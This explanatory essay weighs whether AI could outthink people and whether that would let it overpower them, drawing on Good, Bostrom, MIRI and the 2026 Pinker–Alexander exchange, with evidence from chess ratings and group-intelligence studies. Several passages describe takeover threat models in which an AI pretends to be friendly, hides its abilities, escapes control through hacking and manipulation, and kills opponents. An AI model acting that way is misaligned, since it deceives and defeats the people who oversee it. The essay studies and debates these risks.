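# Whether AI could outthink people, and whether that would make it dangerous

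## What outthinking people would mean, and how the dispute arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work people need their minds to do, such as translating, planning, writing programs and proving theorems. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that machines could one day think better than any person, and that people might then lose control of them. Critics reply that power depends on much besides thinking, or that a clever machine would have no reason to harm anyone.

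The worry is common among people who know the technology. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The survey measures opinion, and a researcher who answers "10%" still expects neither to happen, but it shows that AI researchers disagree about the danger.

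### The terms

In this dispute, intelligence means the ability to solve problems and reach goals. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defines it as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and adds that the goal comes from somewhere else. People disagree about whether intelligence is one general quantity that a machine could have more of, or a collection of separate skills.

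General intelligence is competence that carries over to many kinds of problem, including ones the system never met in training. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to one Wikipedia credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A chess program meets neither definition, because it plays superbly but can't do unrelated tasks such as booking a train ticket. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) mentions a stronger version of superintelligence, in which the system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. That standard is much higher, since a machine could be better at engineering than any living engineer and still know and do less than all engineers together.

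An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. An agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. An AI system is misaligned if its aims differ from those its makers or users intended. "Aim" can mean just the result towards which the system's behaviour tends, without implying feelings or desires. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis sees an older example of the same problem in governments and corporations, which people designed to serve them but which "have developed goals of their own". His remark appears in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a 2015 digest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

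Power is the ability to bring about outcomes despite resistance. It depends on resources, allies and position as well as intelligence, so outthinking people should be distinguished from outmaneuvering or dominating them. Outthinking people means reaching better answers, predictions or plans than they do. Outmaneuvering them means getting one's way while they are trying to prevent it. Dominating them means getting into a position where they can no longer prevent anything that matters.

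A world chess champion can outthink everyone she plays, but that would not be enough to make her mayor. Her gift for calculation might help a little with campaign strategy, but her rivals would have a party, donors, volunteers and twenty years of favours to call in, and voters would not care about her chess. Even if she outmanoeuvred her rivals and took office, she would not dominate the town unless she could also make sure that no later election removed her. The differences between outthinking, outmanoeuvring and dominating rivals are easy to miss in chess, because both players start with the same pieces and see the whole board, so the result depends almost entirely on thinking.

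Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Amadori and colleagues explain as a lead so great that its holder can achieve military and economic dominance over everyone else.

### The chain of claims

The alarming conclusion, that AI could overpower humanity of its own accord, needs four claims:

1. AI comes to think better than people.
2. It has aims that conflict with theirs.
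3. It acts on those aims.
4. People, with their institutions and their own tools, fail to stop it.

All four have to hold, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 70% likely, given the ones before it, will put the chance of all four at 24%. At 50% a step, the chance is about 6%. A difference of twenty percentage points on each step can therefore lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of four, which partly explains why informed people give such different numbers.

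In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says that Alexander has put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. If all of that risk runs through these four claims, Alexander must think each of them, on average, at least 67% to 76% likely. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) praises in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Pinker has a point about the precision, since nobody has measured any of the four probabilities. He has also objected to this whole way of arguing. In a 2023 comment, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he described people who worry about AI as stringing together "one dubious assumption after another".

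The objection is fair against anyone who doesn't multiply the probabilities of the claims, but it has less force if the claims support one another, as they do to some extent. A machine that plans slightly better than people would be much easier to stop than one that plans vastly better, so the fourth claim becomes more likely as the margin in the first claim grows. A good part of the dispute is about how large that margin must be for the rest of the argument to hold.

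People take four positions on these claims. Those who believe that a more intelligent system could outmaneuver its makers accept all four, usually as likely enough to act on and seldom as certain. Others think human power comes from cooperation, feeling and life in groups. They dispute the fourth claim, since they can accept that a machine thinks better than any person, and even that it means harm, and still expect people to stop it.

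Some people, including Pinker in his 2015 essay, dispute the second claim, about conflicting aims, by arguing that intelligence brings no wish to dominate. The essay also bears on the third claim, because Pinker expects engineers to build in safeguards as they go, with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters, and he sees no reason why a machine would want to disable them.

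The last position stresses knowledge, experiments and institutions. Its defenders doubt that general thinking ability is a single thing that can keep growing, and they doubt that thought alone achieves much without data, materials and other people's consent. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist whose essay is also in the MIRI digest, summarizes the position: "The smartest person is not always the most successful".

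Superintelligence could also be dangerous in a way that the chain of four claims doesn't cover. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines" by predicted outcome. The extinction doctrine closely matches the four claims: people lose control of a superintelligence, and it destroys or permanently disempowers them. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but does not overturn the economic and military order. Proponents of the dominance doctrine predict that the first state or company to build a superintelligence will overpower all the others, and they assume that its operators will keep it under control. Even if someone refuted the second claim by showing that AI systems always do as their operators wish, a few people could still use a superintelligence to dominate most of humanity.

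### From Good's paper to the exchange of 2026

The modern form of the idea goes back to Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and reasoned that it could also design machines better than itself. His abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early (copy at Virginia Tech). But he also saw the problem of control, and in his most famous sentence he calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it (reproduced on Bookmate).

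Nearly fifty years later Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, gave the worry its best-known statement in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He said people have one advantage, in that they make the first move.

The book helped to set off a wider argument. In January 2015 the online magazine Edge asked scientists and writers its annual question, and its publisher, John Brockman (2015), collected 186 short answers in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* In one of them, *Irrational Machines and Humans*, the psychologist Robert Provine (2015) predicted that "humans will prevail" because they are social and emotional creatures whose cunning and teamwork would confuse a machine.

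In his essay on subjugation, which answered the same question, Pinker granted that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but he thought this unlikely in practice and called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow". That last judgement has proved wrong. By October 2026 Alexander could point to an unreleased OpenAI model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Of the four claims in the chain, the one about thinking has gained by far the most support since 2015. The other three do not follow from it, and people now argue more about them.

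Pinker and Alexander had been on opposite sides for some time. Pinker expressed doubts about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In 2022 both men joined a many-sided debate over whether making language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) larger would also make them more intelligent. Alexander later coauthored "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system pretends to be on humanity's side until it no longer needs to, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

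The direct exchange began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him on X to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine *Quillette*. He called such debates a spectator sport and offered written arguments instead. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He addressed four of Pinker's arguments in order and called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker published a long answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in *Quillette* on 23 November.

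Alexander argues that AI systems become more intelligent with each generation, that they need not stop at the human level, and that the result could be the end of humanity. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He therefore considers most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous".

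### What both sides accept

The two men are closer than the tone of their letters suggests. Robbins, whose piece of 27 November is a parody in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, noticed that both call AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. The parody's subtitle, "Smarter at what?", fairly summarizes their remaining disagreement on the first claim. Even there, each concedes something. Alexander accepts that improvement will eventually level off, and disputes only that anyone has a good argument for where. Pinker's first letter ran under a line that described the dangers of AI as real.

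Most sceptics similarly concede that AI could be dangerous through misuse or error, neither of which depends on the four claims. When AI is misused, a person supplies the harmful aims. Pinker's 2015 essay considers an evil genius who releases a battalion of robots. He allows that "in theory it could happen", but says the villain would need loyal and competent helpers, perfect secrecy and a lot of luck.

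In another of the 2015 essays in the MIRI digest, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan worry about people putting machines in charge of decisions that the machines are not intelligent enough to make. They expect this problem to arise before any caused by machines that are too intelligent.

Some sceptics think the larger fear makes it harder to deal with these smaller ones. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) appeared in September 2026, two days before Pinker's first letter and in the same magazine. It discusses how an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Korman saw in the breach a mundane danger that the AI companies were making worse by their fixation on "a coming machine god".

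## The case that a more intelligent system could outmaneuver its makers

People who expect a misaligned superintelligence to win usually start by comparing abilities, not with a particular weapon or plot. They argue that minds can exceed human ability, that general ability includes strategy, persuasion and invention, and that whoever is much better at these tends to get their way. An AI system far above the human level, with aims that conflict with people's, would therefore probably prevail. They take the conflict of aims for granted here, so the remaining questions are how far AI could surpass people at thinking and whether better thinking would be enough to beat them.

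*The Problem*, an essay MIRI published in August 2025, makes the case most bluntly. The institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. A month later, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book whose title states their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alexander's estimate is far lower, but he relies on much the same comparison of abilities.

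### No ceiling at the human level

Good reasoned that if an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, the new machine could design one better still, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He recalled a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it fears losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

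Good also answered a more practical objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody had any reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good thought that anyone who could build such a machine could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this guess, but the important point is that the human level is not a natural place for an engineer to stop.

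Good was unsure whether the explosion would turn out well. He put an enormous value on the machine but added that "the sign is uncertain". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already named utopia and "the extermination of the human race" as possible results. Turing voiced the worry even earlier, saying in 1951 that we should expect the machines at some stage "to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

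MIRI adds that the width of the human birth canal limited how large a brain could evolve, while engineers who want ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. It also cites the speed of transistors, which switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and the progress of Go programs, which went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

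On some tasks, no system could do much better than people. An investigation on the forum page *The Power of Intelligence* gives the example of predicting chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days, and greater intelligence can't change that. But nobody has found a comparable limit just above human ability in programming, engineering or planning. This step has the best support of any in the argument.

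### Strategy, persuasion and invention

A system could surpass every mathematician and still be hopeless at getting its way. The argument therefore needs an AI that is also good at the skills of conflict. Bostrom lists six of these and calls them "cognitive superpowers". Katja Grace summarized them in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book:

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
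|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware and money, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

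A system would not need all six superpowers at the start. If it were very good at AI research, it could give itself the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, and after a while it does most of the improving. It acquires the remaining superpowers and makes a long-term plan. It pretends to be friendly while it prepares and acts openly only in the final stage, which it might begin by killing its opponents.

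As evidence that one system might have all these skills, Alexander notes that from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the systems best at translating have also been the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in either. This is good evidence about skills that leave a large written record, but weaker evidence about skills that don't. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise, usually because it does not exist anywhere.

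A chess program can play millions of games against itself before it meets an opponent, but no AI system can practice overthrowing a government that way. Human plotters get hardly any practice either, though, and the system only has to be better than its opponents. This lack of practice makes it less likely that an AI would be superb at everything from the start, but it doesn't mean that only humans can be skilled at conflict.

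### Speed, copies and tireless work

A machine could also have advantages that don't depend on greater intelligence. A system no more insightful than a competent engineer could still think faster than the engineer, work through the night and never tire. It could also be duplicated in about the time it takes to copy a large file, whereas training another engineer takes years. In *Superintelligence 5*, another of her guides to Bostrom, Grace adds that copies could have the same goals and that some kinds of AI could share memories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that copying could make AI systems far more numerous than people as well as more powerful.

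A simple sum shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose someone runs 10,000 copies of a system at 20 times human speed:

10,000 copies × 20 = 200,000 person-years of thought per year

The figure is even larger in working years. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so copies that never stop would do the work of about 876,000 employees. MIRI describes a more extreme case, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people and so get through roughly two centuries of thought every week. MIRI calls this a minimum for what a superintelligence could do.

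The sum assumes that the copies can usefully work in parallel. Often they can't. Grace's example is looking up a fact on the internet: one person at ten times the speed would find it ten times faster, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, then *N* workers speed the job up by

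1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

If 5% of the work must be done in sequence, 10,000 copies finish about 20 times sooner than one copy would. Running each copy at 20 times human speed brings the total speedup to about 400 times. That is still a large advantage, but it is one five-hundredth of the 200,000 times obtained by multiplying the number of copies by their speed.

The history of science gives another reason for caution. In the discussion under Grace's guide, the commenter Phil Goetz used four lists of major advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. He blamed poor organisation. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick form of carbon, replied that the easy experiments had already been done. Goetz's count is informal, but under either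 explanation a large increase in the number of minds brings a much smaller increase in discoveries.

The calculation also holds only if there are enough chips to run all the copies. Those chips are in data centres that companies own, power and use to serve paying customers. An AI system working against its operators would have to divert that capacity without anyone noticing, or run far fewer copies.

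Finally, the calculation leaves out time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a project needs nine years of thought and one year of experiments. At 20 times the speed, the thinking takes just over five months, but the experiments still take a year, so the whole project goes about seven times faster. Even infinitely fast thought would make it only ten times faster. MIRI concedes this point, noting that a car that goes 100 times faster doesn't let you do your shopping 100 times faster, because you still have to spend time in the store.

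In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thinking can replace some of the experiments, because a better thinker often realizes that earlier observations already contain the answer. MIRI compares software developers, who test several designs a day, with designers of space probes, who plan carefully and simulate because each real test is slow and expensive. A very fast mind could plan and simulate everything that carefully. It might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow faster experiments than large equipment.

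This reply is convincing where people already have an exact theory, as they do for the orbits of space probes. It is less convincing for the human immune system, or for whether a certain general will obey an order, because no one can yet calculate the answers from what is already known.

### Foreseeing the winner without foreseeing the moves

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would outmaneuver its makers. Those who expect it to win consider this the wrong question, and they usually explain why with chess. An amateur playing Stockfish, the leading chess program, can be very confident that he will lose, even though he can't predict its moves. If he could predict them, he would play as well as Stockfish himself.

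Chess ratings show how such a prediction works. The expected score of the weaker player is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the gap between the two ratings. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, a rating of 2853 and Stockfish 14 an estimated 3549. The gap is 696 points, so the formula gives Carlsen fewer than two points from a hundred games. Titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large. Still, nobody has to know a single move to make them.

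MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, as asking people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard, on which machines look further ahead and take more information into account than people do. He says "the assumption is that at some point we will lose". MIRI thinks the real world would be harder for people to defend than a chessboard, because an attacker would have so many more options that defenders could anticipate a hundred of them and still miss the one it used.

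People who believe an AI could outmaneuver its makers can be right even if they can't name the AI's plan. But the same reasoning does little to show that the AI would win. People trust the prediction that Stockfish will win because chess programs have played an immense number of games under fixed rules, and no AI system has a comparable record in contests against governments.

Luck may also matter more outside chess. A commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that in an uncertain world greater intelligence helps only on average, over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. A genius would do hardly better than anyone else at a single forecast of next year's weather. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would not risk everything on one attempt. It would hide its abilities, make itself indispensable or undetectable, and attack only from a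 position of strength, preparing several attacks at once if necessary.

### From better skills to victory

The comparison with gorillas is meant to connect ability directly with power. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that humanity owes its dominant position to mental capabilities that other animals lack. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls the worry that people could end up in the gorillas' place "the gorilla problem."

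The comparison also suggests that people could lose out to machines that don't hate them, since gorillas have suffered less from human malice than from human use of their land. In the podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares described human extinction the same way, saying that if the machines don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". His reasoning depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals all have reason to gather resources.

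Some people hope that a superintelligence would prefer to trade with humans, because in economic theory even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering or replacing the weaker one, as people replaced horses with cars.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence reliably brings greater power. In a review of Bostrom's book that Grace quotes, he observes that brains grew far more in the long period before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a person as a person compares to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since mice are still plentiful even though elephants are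 more intelligent.

Davis's point shows that the animal comparison can prove little. Humans are the only species that has turned intelligence into dominance over the planet, and they did so in large groups that passed on knowledge for thousands of generations. We therefore can't tell from the gorillas' fate how much of that power came from individual brains. But Davis's point doesn't show that a superintelligence would be harmless, because an elephant can't invent traps or poison and a superintelligence presumably could.

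The case depends most on the premise that greater skill would lead to power, which its defenders argue for least. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to. They cite Bostrom and Russell, then openly assume the claim and invite readers who doubt it to treat the rest of their argument as conditional.

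Whether a more intelligent system could outmaneuver its makers depends heavily on how much more capable it is. As Grace explains, Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A system that surpassed all of humanity together at strategy, hacking, research and persuasion would win almost by definition. But one that was only better than the best human at each would be in a much weaker position, because it would face armies, police forces and security companies together, and they would have AI systems of their own.

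A system that is better than people at every part of a plan can still fail at the whole. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and the system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, higher than any human plotter could expect. The plan would then work about 35% of the time. MIRI would reply that the system can try several plans and needs only one to succeed. Three independent plans with a 35% chance each would give it a 73% chance. But the plans would be independent only if the failure of one did not put people on guard, and a failed takeover would likely make them search for the others.

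MIRI expects a more intelligent system to win through better technology, as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. But the modern army would arrive with weapons that an industrial economy had already built, whereas an AI system would have to get its weapons made, by people or by robots, before anyone stopped it.

Much also depends on how quickly AI surpasses people. MIRI wrote that AI vastly outperforms people at a skill as soon as it has that skill at all, or very soon afterwards. In the comments on *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a critic called this false for Go, chess, mathematics and programming. A defender of the essay admitted the exaggeration and offered "within just a handful of years" instead. The critic thought even this correction changed the argument a good deal, because people would then have several years to study systems of roughly human ability and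 use them for safety work. The critic judged that a three-year window would make a takeover look about three times less likely.

Yudkowsky answered with a story about a dragon. A city that raises one can learn a lot from the hatchling, but it has to apply those lessons correctly the first time the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day to grow up or ten years. His opponents accepted that there would be such a first time, but not that the lessons would probably fail. One of them remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The dragon story shows that some danger remains however slowly AI improves. An estimate above 90% also requires the danger to stay as high as it would be if AI improved quickly, which the story does not show.

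### The charge of magic

Critics complain that arguments like these treat intelligence like magic, because whatever obstacle the critics name, the answer is that a superintelligence would think of a way round it. According to *Resources for Chapter 6* in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, their chapter "We'd Lose" deals with the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics.

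People who think a more intelligent system could outmaneuver its makers argue that humans are poor judges of what the laws of physics allow, not that such a system could break those laws. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), which carries Scott Alexander's essays, makes this argument with a story about a chimpanzee. The chimp climbs a tree and feels safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

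*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* makes a similar point with a human example. Trevor Rainbolt, who is famous for working out where photographs were taken, once correctly placed a picture of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia. Most people would have called that impossible, but he did it with an ordinary human brain.

These examples are a good answer to anyone who says "I can't see how, so it can't happen". But they don't make any particular feat more likely, and people are better placed to foresee what a smarter system could do than the chimp, who knew no physics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues, for example, that the physics of producing energy is so well understood that whatever a superintelligence built to produce it would probably be something people had at least considered.

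The case is stronger when it doesn't depend on inventions that no one can yet imagine. Criminals already steal money through computer networks, and spies already persuade officials to betray their governments. MIRI's nation of scientists would be extraordinarily fast and numerous, but its members would not need to be smarter than human geniuses. A critic who grants that such a group could exist has to argue that it would run short of knowledge, materials or willing helpers, rather than that the scenario breaks the laws of nature.

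## The case that human power comes from living and working in groups

Many anthropologists and psychologists attribute human dominance more to living in large groups, learning from one another and building on what earlier generations worked out than to better brains, the explanation used in the comparison with gorillas. If they are right, a machine could think better than any individual and still lack most of what made humans powerful, which would give people a much better chance of stopping it.

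### Cunning, teamwork and unpredictability

Provine, who also wrote a book about laughing, yawning and hiccupping, made a popular version of this case in his short essay of 2015. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cunning, deception, revenge, suspicion and unpredictability are useful in a conflict, because they confuse less flexible opponents.
2. Social life joins people into a "superorganism", with teamwork and an intelligence spread across its members.
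3. Machines have neither of these advantages.
4. People would therefore win a clash with their machines.

The claim about machines is the weakest. Provine supports it by observing that people were "far from building" teams of scheming robots, which was true in 2015 but doesn't show that machines must always lack such abilities. He doesn't say they must, and he leaves open whether engineers could program deception or revenge into a machine, how social machines would organise their teamwork, and whether groups of them would develop politics and traditions. His confidence that humans will prevail is therefore justified only while machines lack these abilities. He remarks that real emotion would take more than superficial imitation, but a bluff can work even if the bluffer feels nothing.

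His claim about unpredictability is better than it looks. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random, with equal odds, will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent, because there is no pattern to find.

A desire for revenge can also be useful. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that a driver who visibly commits to going straight will beat a rational opponent, whose best remaining choice is to swerve. Similarly, people known to retaliate no matter how much it harms them might deter an enemy that calculates better than they do.

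But machines can use both tricks. Computers can choose at random more easily than people can. The commenter's own historical example is the Cold War argument that a threat to retaliate would be more credible if the decision were left to automated weapons instead of people. Another participant mentions that chimpanzees are better than people at some games that reward random play. Chimpanzees have gained little power from this, so if anything in Provine's list explains human dominance, it is more likely to be teamwork.

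### How a group can know more than its members

The scientific case for teamwork rests on cultural evolution, the process by which people gradually accumulate knowledge and techniques by learning from others. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, describe a community of people who learn from one another as a "collective brain". Each generation copies the skills of the last, usually from whoever seems best at them, and adds a few improvements, some by accident. Most inventions combine ideas already in circulation, which would explain why several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection.

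Some ideas are hard to think of but easy to copy. The wheel seems to have had only one origin, in Eurasia, yet once people had seen a cart they could put wheels into mills and clocks. Henrich and Muthukrishna contrast this view of invention with "the myth of the heroic brain", which they illustrate with a 1997 line by Pinker about a person who "racks his brain" and invents something. They disagree with Pinker about how invention works, although he shares Provine's doubts about an AI takeover.

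If the theory is right, people should become more inventive when they can learn from more people. In one set of experiments, volunteers learned from earlier volunteers how to tie climbing knots or edit a picture, and then taught the next group. Some had more teachers than others. By the final generation, the worst performer with many teachers did better than the best performer with few. Patents per person in American counties also doubled in the two decades after the railway arrived, but railways bring customers and investment too, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

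More contact does not always help. If everyone hears at once about the first decent solution, they may all adopt it and neglect an approach that would have worked better. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 but largely vanished after Henry Ford introduced the cheaper Model T in 1908. Ten thousand copies of one AI system with shared memories would face an extreme form of this risk, since they would have perfect contact and very little diversity.

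The theory also predicts that small groups will lose skills by chance. Suppose two people in each generation know how to build a boat, and each has a 20% chance of dying without teaching a successor. The chance that both fail in a given generation is 4%, and the chance that the skill disappears at some point over 25 generations is 64%. With ten boatbuilders per generation, the chance that all fail in a given generation is about one in ten million.

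Tasmania is the best-known and most disputed example. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland, and archaeologists have found bone tools in older layers but not in later ones. In 2004 Henrich blamed the loss of tools on the population's small size and isolation. Critics such as the anthropologist Dwight Read reply that the Tasmanians may have given up tools they didn't need, and that the harshness of a people's environment may explain their tools better than the size of their population does. The argument for the collective brain doesn't depend on Tasmania, because the experiments also support it and nobody disputes that most people rely on skills they could not have invented.

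Smaller groups allow a more direct test of how much individual intelligence matters. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether a group has a general ability of its own, as a person does. They studied 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over scarce resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores. That factor also predicted how well a group then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18 with checkers performance, too weak to distinguish from chance.

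Across both studies, a group's general ability had a correlation of 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.26 with their skill at reading other people's emotions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so average intelligence accounted for only about 2% of the variation in group ability, and skill at reading emotions for only about 7%. Groups also did better when members took more equal turns at speaking. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict a group's ability, which counts against the idea that groups succeed because their members feel close to one another.

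Later research has been mixed. *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no general factor in groups that worked together by computer. Three further studies, with 312 people, nearly reversed the original result, with individual IQ accounting for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson also argued that the evidence for a general factor was still insufficient, and Woolley, Kim and Malone replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

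*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), the largest analysis, combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supports the factor but finds a larger role for individual skill than the 2010 paper did. How members worked together best predicted a group's ability, followed by individual skill. So having clever members probably helps a group but isn't enough. None of these studies included a member far more capable than any human, so they don't show how much such a member would add to a group, or how well a group without one would do against it.

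### What separates people from other apes

Anderson (2015), in *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, called thinking "our super-power" and said that it had allowed humans to take over the planet. If so, people should be better than other apes at most kinds of thinking from an early age. If human power comes mainly from culture instead, small children might be no better than other apes at handling objects but much better at learning from others.

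Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, in close contact with people. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 kinds of task. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as it moved and judging which of two amounts was larger. The social tasks included understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

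| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks overall, and far worse at using the stick. But they were more than eight times as likely to learn a solution by watching. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children later use these skills to acquire most of their other skills.

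The paper also mentions a different explanation. The children did better than the apes at some physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause, such as guessing from a rattle which container held the reward. The special human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That ability would be just as useful to an engineer working alone.

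The age gap also limits what the results show. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children had matched much older animals, and older children might have beaten them at everything. The tests also may not detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the same tests. The study by Herrmann and colleagues is good evidence that people learn from each other unusually well from an early age, but weaker evidence that they have no other mental advantage.

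The writer David Chapman argues from history instead. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a participant quotes a passage from Chapman's book *Better without AI*, which says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Chapman says powerful technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and the enormous gains of the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains. In his view, people who expect a superintelligence to have superpowers rarely explain what those powers would be or how intelligence would produce them.

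The dates mostly support him. Human skulls probably stopped growing at least 200,000 years ago, according to Henrich and Muthukrishna, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. For about 94% of that time, then, people had brains as large as ours but no farms, cities or writing. Anyone who says that brains alone bring power has to explain why these took so long to appear.

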